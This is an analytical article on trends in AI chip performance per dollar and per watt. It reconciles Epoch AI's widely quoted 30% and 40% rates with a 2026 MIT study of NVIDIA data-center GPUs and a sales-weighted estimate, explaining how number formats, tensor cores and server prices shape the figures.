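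An FP32 trend leaves out the gain from switching to FP16 on tensor cores. From 2010 to 2023, FP32 speed grew 35% a year, or about 50-fold in total. A developer who also made the switch gained another factor of 8, for a total of about 400, or 59% a year. Switching formats on the same chip doesn't change its price or power rating, so performance per dollar and per watt also gain a factor of 8. Performance per dollar then grows about 63% a year instead of 39%, and performance per watt about 48% instead of 26%. These rates are rough, and projecting them forward would be a mistake because a developer can switch from FP32 to FP16 only once.

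Epoch AI's later data show somewhat larger speedups for TF32 (6 times) and FP16 (11 times), and the same speedup for INT8 (13 times). Epoch AI fitted a separate trend line to each format and measured its average distance from the FP32 line, starting around 2016, rather than averaging ratios for individual chips. It concluded that the new formats account for about half of the improvement since their introduction. This is correct if improvement is counted in doublings, since nine years of growth at 36% a year make four doublings and a speedup of 11 to 13 times adds about three and a half.

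The same page says the H100 is 59 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32, but the speeds listed there give a factor of 30. The factor of 59 matches the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity.

The distance between trend lines is meaningful only if the lines are close to parallel. Epoch AI thinks they have been so far, and its later estimate of 36% a year for FP16 speed is close to the FP32 rate. But the FP16 data are inconsistent, because they use the speed of the H100's general units (130 TFLOP/s) but the tensor speed of NVIDIA's 2024 B200 (2,200 TFLOP/s).

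Tensor cores have clearly sped up more than general units in NVIDIA's flagship chips, and *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes this widening gap. FP16 on tensor cores was 8 times as fast as FP32 on general units in the V100, about 16 times in the A100 of 2020, 15 times in the H100 and about 35 times in the B200. From the V100 to the B200, FP32 speed rose fourfold and tensor speed 18-fold. For these chips, the FP32 trend therefore misses continuing growth as well as a one-time jump. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for putting tensor and general units into a single series because the two compete for space on the chip.

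Newer formats were already replacing FP32 in training when the 2023 study came out, but the study cited a 2020 book for the claim that FP32 was still the most widely used format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 of 837 notable models. FP16 and later BF16 were each used in half of new models about three years after their introduction and became the default within five. FP8 was just emerging in 2025 and would become standard around 2028 if it followed the same pattern. A language model classified the formats and made 8 mistakes in a check of 194 cases, but the missing data on many recent leading models is a larger problem than these errors.

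FP32 remains useful for long comparisons because nearly every GPU has an FP32 speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* still charts FP32 performance and warns that modern training usually runs in faster, less precise formats.

Training speed rises less than peak speed when developers move to smaller number formats. NVIDIA trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on its GB200 system, which uses chips of the same generation as the B200. Training was 1.33 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and 1.59 times as fast in a 4-bit format. Peak speed should double with FP8 and quadruple with the 4-bit format, since they use half and a quarter as many bits as BF16. Training sped up less partly because NVIDIA kept some of the model in BF16, including the last four layers in the 4-bit run.

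## The widely quoted rates for leading chips

News articles and reference works that state how fast AI chips improve often rely on two figures that Epoch AI published in October 2024, rather than on the 2022 or 2023 study. Epoch AI estimated that leading chips gain about 30% a year in performance per dollar and about 40% a year in performance per watt. The 30% rate fits the data-center GPUs released since 2017 fairly well, but it is too low for the whole decade because much of the decade's gain came with a single chip, NVIDIA's V100.

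### How the figures spread

Both figures accompanied a new public database of machine learning hardware. In the announcement, Epoch AI wrote that leading chips had become 30% more cost-effective each year. Rahman (2024) gave the same rate in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, and the 40% rate for energy efficiency in a companion note published the same day. The most energy-efficient chips at the time, using FP16 on tensor cores, were Meta's in-house MTIA, at up to 2.1 TFLOP/s per watt, and the H100, at up to 1.4.

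Both rates then appeared in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The body of the chapter credits Epoch AI, but the list of highlights at the front mentions only "new research", and the web version of that list, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), doesn't name Epoch AI. EMARKETER's *AI adoption and investment surge while payoff lags*, a news item from a market research company, then credited Stanford and shortened the claim to hardware costs for AI "dropping 30% globally per year". That is wrong if taken literally, because leading chips have become more expensive even though the cost of a given amount of computing speed has fallen.

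None of these publications explains how Epoch AI measured prices or how uncertain the rate is. The 30% figure also appears with two different meanings. Rahman's title describes a 30% annual gain in performance per dollar, which cuts the cost of a given speed by 23% a year (1 − 1/1.30). Stanford HAI describes a 30% annual fall in cost, which raises performance per dollar by 43% a year (1/0.70 − 1). Over ten years, performance per dollar would improve 14-fold at the first rate and 35-fold at the second. Stanford HAI attributes its version to Epoch AI, so both wordings may have started there.

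Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says leading chips do about 10 times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, but uses neither rate in its discussion of chip performance and efficiency. A 10-fold gain over a decade is 26% a year, while 40% a year would give a 29-fold gain. The 2025 edition compared NVIDIA's B100, from 2024, with the P100 and found a 34-fold gain in eight years. Both editions use Epoch AI's data, and if the 2026 edition also starts from the P100, its 10-fold figure is much too low.

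Epoch AI has kept only one of the two rates. Its *AI energy use* still put the gain in performance per watt at roughly 40% a year in 2026, but its *Trends in AI* now shows the newer, sales-weighted 49% a year for performance per dollar.

### One-eighth of a server

Epoch AI calculated the 30% figure from the full cost of a DGX, NVIDIA's own server with eight GPUs, rather than the price of a chip. It took the server's cost at the time each GPU came out and divided by eight, so the result includes a share of everything else in the server, such as the links between the GPUs. Epoch AI wanted to compare GPUs on an equal basis, and a GPU module can't train a model without the rest of a server.

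Epoch AI then adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, which tracks the prices that sellers in the industry receive. It divided each GPU's price by the index at the time of release and multiplied the result by the index for October 2022, when the H100 came out. An industry index can rise faster or more slowly than consumer prices, and a difference of one percentage point a year changes the measured rate of improvement by slightly more than a point.

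This method excludes TPUs and AMD's chips because DGX servers contain only NVIDIA GPUs. It also excludes NVIDIA GPUs older than the P100, which was the chip in the first DGX. That probably left four generations in October 2024. Epoch AI's description of the method doesn't give the number of chips or a confidence interval, and Rahman's energy note doesn't give an interval either.

Stanford HAI's 2025 charts, which use Epoch AI's data, cover exactly these four generations at 16-bit precision. They show speed and speed per dollar but no prices. Dividing speed by speed per dollar gives the price of each chip, and multiplying that by eight gives the cost of an eight-chip server.

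| Chip | FP16 speed, TFLOP/s | GFLOP/s per dollar | Implied price | Implied server price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21.2 | 1.3 | $16,300 | $130,000 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 6.7 | $18,700 | $149,000 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 13 | $24,000 | $192,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 22 | $45,000 | $360,000 |

For the P100, the table uses the speed of the SXM module, the version in the DGX. Stanford HAI's speed chart shows the slower PCIe card, which would imply a P100 price of $14,400. With either speed, the implied prices are far above the $5,700 and $34,000 that Epoch AI lists for the P100 and H100 chips alone, so they are almost certainly shares of a server's price.

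Including the server makes progress look faster. Between the P100 and the H100, the chip price rose sixfold, but the server price per GPU rose only 2.8-fold, because GPUs made up a smaller part of the server's price in 2016. In FP16, the H100 is 17 times as good as the P100 per dollar of server, but only eight or nine times as good per dollar of chip. (With Microway's higher price for the P100 module, the per-chip figure is 13.) The larger number may be more relevant to buyers who need complete servers, but it partly reflects the rest of the server becoming cheaper relative to the chip.

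A line fitted to the four chips, without adjusting for inflation, rises 46% a year if the V100 dates from mid-2017 and the H100 from October 2022. Without the P100, it rises 25% a year. Stanford HAI's 30% fall in cost, equivalent to a 43% gain, is close to the first result, and Rahman's 30% gain is close to the second. Leaving out one chip therefore changes the rate by about as much as reading "30%" as a gain instead of a fall in cost.

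Four chips are too few to tell which is better. The slope of the line fitted to all four is 0.38, with a standard error of 0.12. With so few points, their scatter around the line is poorly known, so a 90% interval extends 2.92 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.645. The interval runs from about 3% to about 110% a year.

### Checking the 2026 overview

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, pairs the 40% annual improvement in performance per watt with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29% a year. Rahman's original note gave two years, so the doubling time is what changed. The overview's figure may come from the 2023 study, which found a doubling time of 2.7 years for the FP32 efficiency of general GPUs.

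The slower rate, 29% a year, nevertheless fits the rest of the overview better than 40% does. Epoch AI writes there that the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is a gain of 32% a year. It also writes that the watts consumed per dollar spent on chips have stayed roughly flat, because efficiency per watt and per dollar have improved at about the same pace. The overview's doubling time for performance per dollar is 2.5 years, or 32% a year. If efficiency per watt grew 40% a year, watts per dollar would fall by 6% a year and nearly halve in a decade. At 29%, they would stay close to flat, rising about 2% a year.

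The second mismatch is in computation per dollar. Doubling every 2.5 years gives a fivefold gain in six years, but the overview also reports that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, which is six years older, and that would be a gain of 60% a year.

The overview's seventeenfold gain more likely comes from Stanford HAI, which had published a ratio of 16.9 from Epoch AI's data the year before. That ratio uses server prices and 16-bit speeds for both chips. If so, the overview combined the prices of chips with a gain calculated from the prices of servers. A change of number format could also explain part of the gap. With the overview's own chip prices, 16-bit speeds give at most a ninefold gain, while using the H100's 8-bit speed raises it to seventeenfold.

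Even the ninefold gain, which involves no change of format and no servers, is well above fivefold. The rest of the difference comes from starting at the P100, which had no tensor cores. By Stanford HAI's figures, speed per dollar rose fivefold from the P100 to the V100, in little more than a year. It rose another 3.3-fold over the next five years, doubling about every three years. A doubling time of 2.5 years is too slow for the first step and slightly too fast for the rest.

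Epoch AI's rates for speed alone vary just as much, mainly because they count different things. The 2024 announcement put growth in raw operations per second at about 20% a year, with gains from tensor cores and smaller formats on top of that. For 16-bit speed, Stanford HAI quoted Epoch AI's estimate as 43% a year, while Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives 36%. The overview gives 60% a year since 2015 for "raw machine learning performance", which probably counts each chip in its fastest format. These rates can't be combined freely with price trends, because the speed trend covers many chips, while the price increase of 35% a year from the P100 to the H100 covers only two flagships. Dividing 1.60 by 1.35 to get 19% annual growth in performance per dollar would mix the two.

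### A leap in 2017 and steadier gains since

A newer calculation shows the same unevenness in energy. In *To Store or To Regenerate*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked when regenerating an AI image for each request becomes cheaper than keeping it on a disk. The answer depends on how fast computation gets cheaper, so they fitted their own trend lines to the data-center GPUs in Epoch AI's database.

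At dense FP16 speeds, they found that the price of a TFLOP/s fell 30% a year and the energy per trillion operations fell 31%. Performance therefore rose 43% a year per dollar and 45% per watt, so their 30%, like Stanford HAI's, is a faster rate than Rahman's. When they fitted lines to speeds at the lowest precision that each chip's tensor cores support, price and energy fell 41% and 42% a year, which are gains of 69% per dollar and 72% per watt.

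Zheng and colleagues give the energy per trillion operations as 14.14 joules for the P100 in 2016, 1.28 for the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 for the B200 in 2024. The V100 came between the P100 and the A100. NVIDIA rates its SXM2 version at 300 watts, the same as the P100 module, and dividing that by the V100's 125 TFLOP/s gives 2.4 joules per trillion operations.

| Period | Chips | Gain in FP16 operations per joule | Yearly rate |
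|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | P100 to A100 | 11× | 82% |
| 2020–2024 | A100 to B200 | 2.9× | 31% |
| 2016–2017 | P100 to V100 | 5.9× | about 490% |
| 2017–2020 | V100 to A100 | 1.9× | 23% |
| 2017–2024 | V100 to B200 | 5.5× | 27% |

Nearly all of the apparent sharp slowdown between the two halves of the decade in the first two rows comes from one step, the V100, as the lower rows show. The 32-fold gain over eight years is five doublings, and the V100 accounts for more than two and a half of them. After 2017, progress was somewhat faster from the A100 to the B200 than from the V100 to the A100.

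Tensor cores explain most of the V100's improvement over the P100. On its general units, the V100 does 31.4 TFLOP/s in FP16, about 1.5 times the P100's rate at the same power. Its tensor cores raise that rate another fourfold. A general unit has to fetch an instruction and move numbers for every few operations, which can use more energy than the arithmetic. A tensor core spreads this overhead over a whole block of a matrix. Later chips have larger and faster tensor cores, but none could repeat the gain from adding them for the first time.

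Rahman's 40% a year lies between the 27% since the V100 and the 54% since the P100. It is somewhat high for recent chips, at least for FP16. The B200 reaches about 2.3 TFLOP/s per watt, which confirms Rahman's guess that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation might overtake the MTIA, but this is only 1.6 times the figure for the H100, which came out two years earlier.

Developers who also moved to a smaller number format gained more. Going from FP16 on an A100 to FP8 on a B200 raises the number of operations per joule by a factor of about 5.8 in four years, or 55% a year, if the model works well enough at the lower precision. In its overview, Epoch AI considers most of the easy gains from smaller formats used up by 2025, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

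Forecasts depend heavily on how one treats the leap. Zheng and colleagues project a 30% yearly fall in price forward to 2045 and call it the more conservative of their two rates. But the example they cite, a fall from $92 per TFLOP/s for the V100 to $16 for the B200 over seven years, is only 22% a year (a gain of 28%, close to Rahman's figure). The 30% rate is probably steeper in large part because of the P100. Over the twenty years of their model, a fall of 30% a year makes computation about 1,250 times cheaper, and a fall of 22% about 140 times. Zheng and colleagues estimate that in the 2040s it will become cheaper to regenerate an image from its prompt than to store it, but at the slower rate this would happen later.

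## The 2026 study of 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs

The 30% and 40% rates for leading chips are based on few GPUs. In a study released in January 2026, Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analyzed NVIDIA's whole data-center line since 2007. They found that FP16 speed per dollar grew 41% a year and speed per watt grew 55%. Much of that growth came from the switch from 32-bit arithmetic on general units to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. Epoch AI treats that switch separately, which is the main reason its rates are lower.

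### One vendor, one product line

The January version of the study covers 101 GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and a later version covers 102. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out gaming and workstation cards, as well as "superchips" that combine a GPU with a CPU. NVIDIA sold more than 100 products from its 2020 chip generation alone, many of them designed for graphics, and including them would add differences that have little to do with progress in computing. The researchers also expected new technology to appear first in the expensive data-center models.

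NVIDIA has more than 90% of data-center GPU sales, so leaving out its rivals makes little difference for most of the period. (Its share of all AI chips is smaller because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are not GPUs.) The omission matters more in recent years. In the later version, Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the fastest GPUs of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and AMD has lately moved slightly ahead in FP16 and in FP64, the 64-bit format that many scientific simulations need. A line through the best GPU from any vendor would therefore end slightly higher than one through NVIDIA's alone.

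The study fitted one set of trends to the whole line and another to the top GPU of each year. The top GPU was the model with the highest average of peak FP16, FP32 and FP64 speeds, among those with a known price. This average favors GPUs that are fast in FP16, because the FP16 figure is by far the largest of the three. The H100, for example, peaks at 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, about 495 in TF32 (which the study counts as FP32) and 67 in FP64, so FP64 makes up 4% of the total.

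The selection produced 18 GPUs. In years without a new flagship design, a variant of an existing one could qualify, as the V100S, the A100X and the H100 NVL did.

### The growth rates

The table gives yearly growth from 2007 to 2025. Speeds are dense peaks on whichever units are fastest.

| Measure | All GPUs | 90% interval | Top GPUs | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 58–67% | 69% | 63–74% |
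| FP32 speed | 51% | 48–55% | 57% | 51–64% |
| Release price | 15% | 12–18% | 23% | 21–25% |
| Rated power (TDP) | 5% | 3–6% | 9% | 6–11% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 38–44% | 37% | 32–43% |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31% | 28–34% | 28% | 23–34% |
| FP16 speed per watt | 55% | 52–59% | 55% | 49–61% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 6–10% | 5% | 3–8% |

For the top GPUs, the two rates for speed per dollar come from dividing growth in speed by growth in price. The intervals are approximate and follow from the sample sizes and R² values that Del Sozzo and colleagues list. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithms that the fitted line accounts for. With n GPUs and a slope of b, the standard error of the slope is

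b × √((1 − R²) / (R² × (n − 2)))

For FP16 speed per dollar across the whole line, b is 0.344, R² is 0.90 and n is 68, the number of GPUs with a known price, which gives a standard error of 0.014. A 90% interval extends 1.67 standard errors either way for 68 GPUs (1.75 for 18), so the estimated growth is 38% to 44% a year. The study uses robust standard errors, which allow the scatter to be wider in some years than in others, so its own intervals may differ a little.

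All these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats each GPU as a separate piece of evidence, but NVIDIA sells the same chip in many versions. The 102 GPUs belong to only 12 chip generations, and the 18 top GPUs belong to 10. If one generation lies above the trend, most of its GPUs do too.

### Faster top GPUs at higher prices

The speed of the top GPUs grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, about 4% more than the 1.62 for the whole line. Their price grew by a factor of 1.23 a year, about 7% more than the 1.15 for the whole line. A buyer who always chose the fastest GPU therefore got slightly less improvement per dollar than the line as a whole.

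The difference in price growth is clear, since the two intervals, 21–25% and 12–18%, do not overlap. The difference in speed per dollar is less certain, because the FP16 slopes are about 0.34 for all GPUs and 0.315 for the top ones, a gap about the size of its standard error. It is safer to conclude that the top GPUs gained no more per dollar than the rest, even though their speed grew faster.

Prices in the top group range from $1,300 to $55,000. Part of the increase pays for more silicon. NVIDIA's largest chips are now about as big as factories can produce, and since 2024 it has joined two of them in one GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues count such a pair as one GPU, which is reasonable because software can use the pair as a single device and the price covers both chips. The high-bandwidth memory in top GPUs also adds to the cost.

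FP16 performance per watt rose 55% a year in both groups. The top GPUs' extra speed came with a matching increase in power, from 171 watts for the C870 to 1,100 watts for the B300. Power barely rose in the rest of the line because a standard PCIe card can draw only about 300 watts. Of the 101 GPUs in the January version, 60 are rated between 200 and 300 watts. The most efficient GPU, at 2.5 TFLOP/s per watt in FP16, is outside the top group, where the highest figure is 2.25.

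Efficiency per watt grew faster than efficiency per dollar, so the power a GPU draws per dollar of its price has fallen. Dividing growth in power by growth in price shows that watts per dollar fell about 9% a year for the whole line and 11% for the top group. Epoch AI's 2026 overview describes watts per dollar as roughly flat. It covers different chips and years, but the MIT data do not support a flat ratio over the long run. Del Sozzo and colleagues suggest that the purchase price may increasingly outweigh electricity in the lifetime cost of a GPU, though they say this still needs confirming.

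As in Epoch AI's 2023 study, memory improved more slowly than arithmetic. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew 5% to 8% a year, and memory capacity per dollar 6% to 9%. Across the whole line, FP16 speed grew about 33% a year faster than bandwidth, so programs limited by memory benefited little from the 41% gain.

### Should every chip count equally?

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Epoch AI's dataset mixes about 170 very different devices, so a rarely used chip affects the trend as much as the GPUs that run most of the world's AI workloads. They consider this one of two reasons why Epoch AI found that FP16 speed grew 36% a year, while they found 62%.

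The objection has some merit for that speed trend, but it doesn't apply to the 30% rate for performance per dollar, because the few chips used to calculate that rate all belong to the product line that the MIT group considers the right one.

The MIT study has a milder form of the same problem, because it counts each NVIDIA model once, however many NVIDIA sold. The H20, a GPU that NVIDIA slowed down to meet US export rules, has about one-fifth of the B300's total processing performance per dollar, yet it affects the trend line as much as an H100 does. The study also counts data-center GPUs separately when they differ only in small features.

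Counting only flagships would not solve the weighting problem. The Next Platform says that NVIDIA does not publish sales by model, and that top models such as the V100, A100 and H100 do not make up most of its data-center GPU shipments or revenue. Epoch AI has since tried to fix the weighting by estimating what buyers spent on each chip, but only for the years from 2023.

A table in the January version of the MIT paper also gives a misleading comparison with Epoch AI. It lists MIT's growth rates for performance per dollar as 33% in FP16 and 24% in FP32, and Epoch AI's as 30% in both formats. The MIT figures are almost certainly in the wrong column, because they and the two figures with sparsity match the study's rates for speed per unit of memory bandwidth. The per-dollar rates in the paper's text and charts are 41% and 31%. With those rates, MIT's figure is 11 points above Epoch AI's in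 FP16, instead of three, and about equal to it in FP32, instead of six points below.

### One series for tensor cores and general units

Del Sozzo and colleagues also attribute the gap to Epoch AI's separating speeds on tensor cores from speeds on general units. They put both in one series and always use the faster units, because the two compete for space on the chip. NVIDIA has been trading general units for tensor cores. FP64 speed in its top GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300 has so few FP64 units that they leave it out of their main FP64 trend. A trend for general units alone would show a slowdown that NVIDIA chose in order to speed up AI work.

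Using a single series makes one-time jumps look like yearly growth. NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, and software that used the format ran on the FP32 units, so the study uses FP32 speed as FP16 speed for those years. The P100 then ran FP16 at twice its FP32 speed, and the V100's tensor cores ran it at eight times that chip's FP32 speed. The FP32 series has a similar jump in 2020, when the study starts counting TF32 on tensor cores as FP32.

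Sparsity is a simple example of how such a jump affects a fitted line. Counting it doubles the stated peak of every GPU since 2020 but leaves earlier GPUs unchanged. This raises the growth rate of FP16 speed per dollar from 41% to 50% a year. Over the study's 18 years, the higher rate makes the total fitted gain about three times as large, even though counting sparsity at most doubles the figure for any GPU. This happens because a least-squares line tilts to fit a step in the data and can overshoot at the ends.

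The same thing happens on a larger scale with FP16. From the C870 to the B300, FP16 speed rose from 0.35 to 2,250 TFLOP/s, a gain of about 6,400 times, or 63% a year. At the fitted rate of 69% a year, the gain would have been about 12,600 times.

The effect of the jump on the slope can be estimated. If every GPU from a certain year onward is faster by a factor F, the slope of the line rises by

ln F × Σ(t − t̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

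where t̄ is the average release year, the upper sum covers only the GPUs after the jump and the lower sum covers all of them. The top group has about one GPU for each year, so the upper sum is about 42 for a jump in 2017 and the lower sum about 532. An eightfold jump then adds 2.08 × 42 / 532, or 0.16, to the slope. Subtracting it leaves these rates:

| Top GPUs, FP16 | One series | Without the eightfold jump |
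|---|---|---|
| Speed | 69% | about 43% |
| Speed per dollar | 37% | about 17% |
| Speed per watt | 55% | about 32% |

Removing the jump closes about three-quarters of the gap between the top group's growth in speed and Epoch AI's 36%. The gap therefore comes more from how the two analyses treat tensor cores than from which chips they include. This calculation is rough and removes only the initial jump. Tensor cores have kept getting faster relative to general units since 2017, and the right-hand column still includes that growth.

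The eightfold jump accounts for more than half of the fitted growth in FP16 speed per dollar, measured in doublings. Its share is large because the jump is eightfold whatever speed is divided by, while the underlying growth is smaller per dollar.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) lists the steady doubling from Epoch AI's 2023 study separately from the gain of up to ten times from specialized hardware. Forecasters can then leave out the gain from specialized hardware.

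A single series fairly describes what developers gained in the past if they moved from FP32 to 16-bit tensor arithmetic, as most did, but it is a poor basis for projections. This is probably the study's view too, since it criticizes NVIDIA's claim of a thousandfold gain in eight years for mixing number formats and does not assume that formats can keep shrinking. It also calls continued improvement at the same rates doubtful, because some of the gains came from short-term measures such as using fewer bits and joining two chips.

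The FP32 rate calls for more caution than the FP16 rate, because programs that need full FP32 precision cannot use TF32. At the chip prices in Epoch AI's overview, speed per dollar rose 7.8-fold from the P100 to the H100 if TF32 counts as FP32, but only 1.06-fold if it does not. Without an eightfold jump in 2020, the top group's FP32 speed per dollar would have grown about 11% a year instead of 28%.

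This also affects how to interpret the 32% yearly gain in performance per dollar reported in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), by Baily, Byrne and colleagues. That paper asks whether generative AI will raise productivity only until most firms have adopted it, as the light bulb did, or keep raising productivity growth for longer. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to the paper's broad sample of cards and its omission of tensor cores.

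The 32% nevertheless nearly matches the MIT study's 31% for FP32, but only by coincidence. The 32% covers general units on all kinds of cards, while the 31% covers data-center GPUs and includes the jump to TF32. On general units alone, data-center GPUs improved much more slowly per dollar than the cards that Baily and colleagues counted, as one would expect if data-center buyers were increasingly paying for tensor cores and memory. Data-center GPUs with tensor cores are the more relevant hardware for a paper about generative AI, so the MIT group's objection is sound even though the numbers agree.

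### Missing prices and inferred speeds

The study includes release prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs, so its per-dollar rates would be misleading if the other third had improved at a different pace. The speeds show no sign of this. Among the 68 priced GPUs, speed per dollar grew 41% a year and price grew 15%, which implies that speed grew 62% a year (1.41 × 1.15), the same rate as for all 102. But the data can't rule out a different trend in the missing prices.

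The known prices are uncertain too. They come from online databases and other sites, including Epoch AI's dataset, so the two research groups' price data are not fully independent. For the B200, Zheng and colleagues use a price of $40,000. The highest FP16 speed per dollar among the MIT study's top GPUs implies about $45,000 for a GPU with the B200's speed. Switching between these prices for one GPU near the end of the period would change the top group's rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A discount that grew over the years would have a larger effect because it would change the slope of the whole fitted line.

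The MIT rates also use nominal prices. With inflation of 2.5% a year, the 41% gain becomes about 45% in real terms, further above Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted 30%.

NVIDIA has published less detail about its latest designs than about earlier ones. The study's specifications for the B100, B200 and B300 are therefore derived from those of HGX systems, NVIDIA's boards that connect several GPUs. These chips come at the end of the period, where a single point has the most influence on the slope of the trend. Even so, overstating the speeds of both the B200 and the B300 by 10% would raise the top group's estimated growth in FP16 speed per dollar by less than half a percentage point.

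## The 2026 estimate weighted by chip sales

In 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that weights each chip by what buyers spent on it, instead of counting each chip model once as the MIT study does. From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate is a good measure of the rated performance buyers got, but nearly all the growth comes from one change of product generation. Rating the newest NVIDIA chip, the GB300, at 8 bits instead of 4 lowers the estimate to about 40% a year.

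### The formula and the data

For each quarter Q, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q) / Σ priceᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q)

TPPᵢ is the total processing performance of chip i. The same answer comes from multiplying each chip's TPP per dollar by its share of the quarter's spending and adding up the results. A chip with 50% of the spending therefore has half the weight in the average, and chips with no sales don't affect it.

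The calculation covers 24 chips, treating the H100 and the H200 (an H100 with more memory) as one. Seven are from NVIDIA, seven are from AMD and six are Google TPUs. The others are two Huawei chips, Amazon's Trainium2 and the Siyuan 590 from the Chinese company Cambricon. The newest NVIDIA entries are the GB200 and GB300, which are Blackwell GPUs sold with NVIDIA CPUs, usually in racks of 72 GPUs. Epoch AI counts each GPU separately.

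Epoch AI has to infer how many of each chip NVIDIA sold. Its *Methodology* starts with the revenue NVIDIA reports for computing hardware, splits it among chips using the company's comments to investors, and divides each chip's share by its estimated price. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell-generation GPUs outside China by October 2025. The corresponding figures from Epoch AI's model are 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

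The TPU sales estimate starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which has the chips manufactured for Google. The Trainium2 estimate starts from Amazon's statement that 1.4 million chips had arrived by early 2026.

Spending on NVIDIA chips is known more accurately than the number of chips sold, because it comes from reported revenue. If Epoch AI's price for a chip is 10% too high, its estimates of units sold and of that chip's performance per dollar are both about 10% too low, but total spending hardly changes.

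Most chips keep one price throughout, with the exception of the H100, which is priced at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. These prices cover the chip module but not the rest of the server, unlike the DGX prices behind the 30% rate. Epoch AI converts all prices to late-2025 dollars with the consumer price index. In nominal dollars, the growth is 45% a year.

### Two quarters worked out

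The table shows the first and last quarters. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100, which provides about 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar at its 2025 price. The last column is the share of spending multiplied by performance per dollar.

| Quarter and chip | Spending, billions | Share of spending | Performance per dollar | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q1 2023** | | | | |
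| A100 | $0.76 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| H100/H200 | $1.83 | 48% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Other | $1.19 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| All chips | $3.78 | 100% | | **0.92** |
| **Q4 2025** | | | | |
| H100/H200 | $0.61 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| GB200 | $15.51 | 26% | 1.76 | 0.45 |
| GB300 | $32.03 | 53% | 2.33 | 1.24 |
| Trainium2 | $1.34 | 2% | 4.38 | 0.10 |
| TPU v6e | $1.63 | 3% | 5.88 | 0.16 |
| Other | $9.00 | 15% | 2.42 | 0.36 |
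| All chips | $60.12 | 100% | | **2.32** |

Google's TPU v6e has by far the highest performance per dollar in the last quarter, but it accounts for only 3% of the spending, so it adds just 0.16 to the average, compared with 1.24 for the GB300. Weighting every row equally would raise the average from 2.32 to 2.96.

The row for other chips matters more at the beginning. In early 2023 it consisted mainly of TPUs and two chips NVIDIA made for China, the A800 and H800. The row accounted for 31% of the spending but 44% of the performance.

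### A flat start and then Blackwell

The table below shows the results of this calculation for all twelve quarters. The last column shows how far each quarter lies from the fitted line, which rises 49% a year.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% | +29% |
| Q2 2023 | 0.87 | 0% | +10% |
| Q3 2023 | 0.87 | 0% | −1% |
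| Q4 2023 | 0.89 | 0% | −7% |
| Q1 2024 | 0.94 | 0% | −11% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% | −17% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 0% | −20% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% | −10% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 47% | +1% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% | +12% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% | +17% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% | +9% |

Epoch AI estimates that the sales-weighted average grew by 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly doubled each year after that. The increase was spread over several quarters because NVIDIA took about a year to replace Hopper with Blackwell in its sales. The average rose by 16% to 25% in each of the four quarters starting at the end of 2024, and by 2% in the last quarter covered.

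A yearly rate of 49% therefore doesn't describe any part of the period well. Chip buyers in early 2024 got little more for a dollar than a year before, while buyers in late 2025 got nearly twice as much.

### Better chips, different buyers and different margins

Almost none of the growth since mid-2024 appears within a single row of Epoch AI's data. The GB200 went from 1.72 in late 2024 to 1.76 a year later, and only because general inflation made its fixed price slightly cheaper in constant dollars. The H100 went from 0.90 to 1.00, mostly because of the lower price Epoch AI assumes for 2025. The average more than doubled in the meantime because buyers moved from the H100 to Blackwell. (A price index that follows the same product over time would show much slower progress.)

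Blackwell chips offer more performance per dollar, so buyers who switch to them benefit from technical progress. But the sales-weighted average can also change because different buyers enter the market or because chips with different profit margins gain share.

The H20, the slowed-down GPU that NVIDIA sold to China, is an example of the first. It offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about 10% of all spending from mid-2024 to early 2025. The US government blocked its export in April 2025, and by the fourth quarter it had disappeared from the data.

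Leaving out the H20 raises the fitted rate only from 49% to 51%, but it makes growth steadier. The average then grows 12% a year instead of 5% between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, and 70% a year instead of 78% from then to the end of 2025. Export policy therefore explains part of both the apparent stagnation and the surge that followed.

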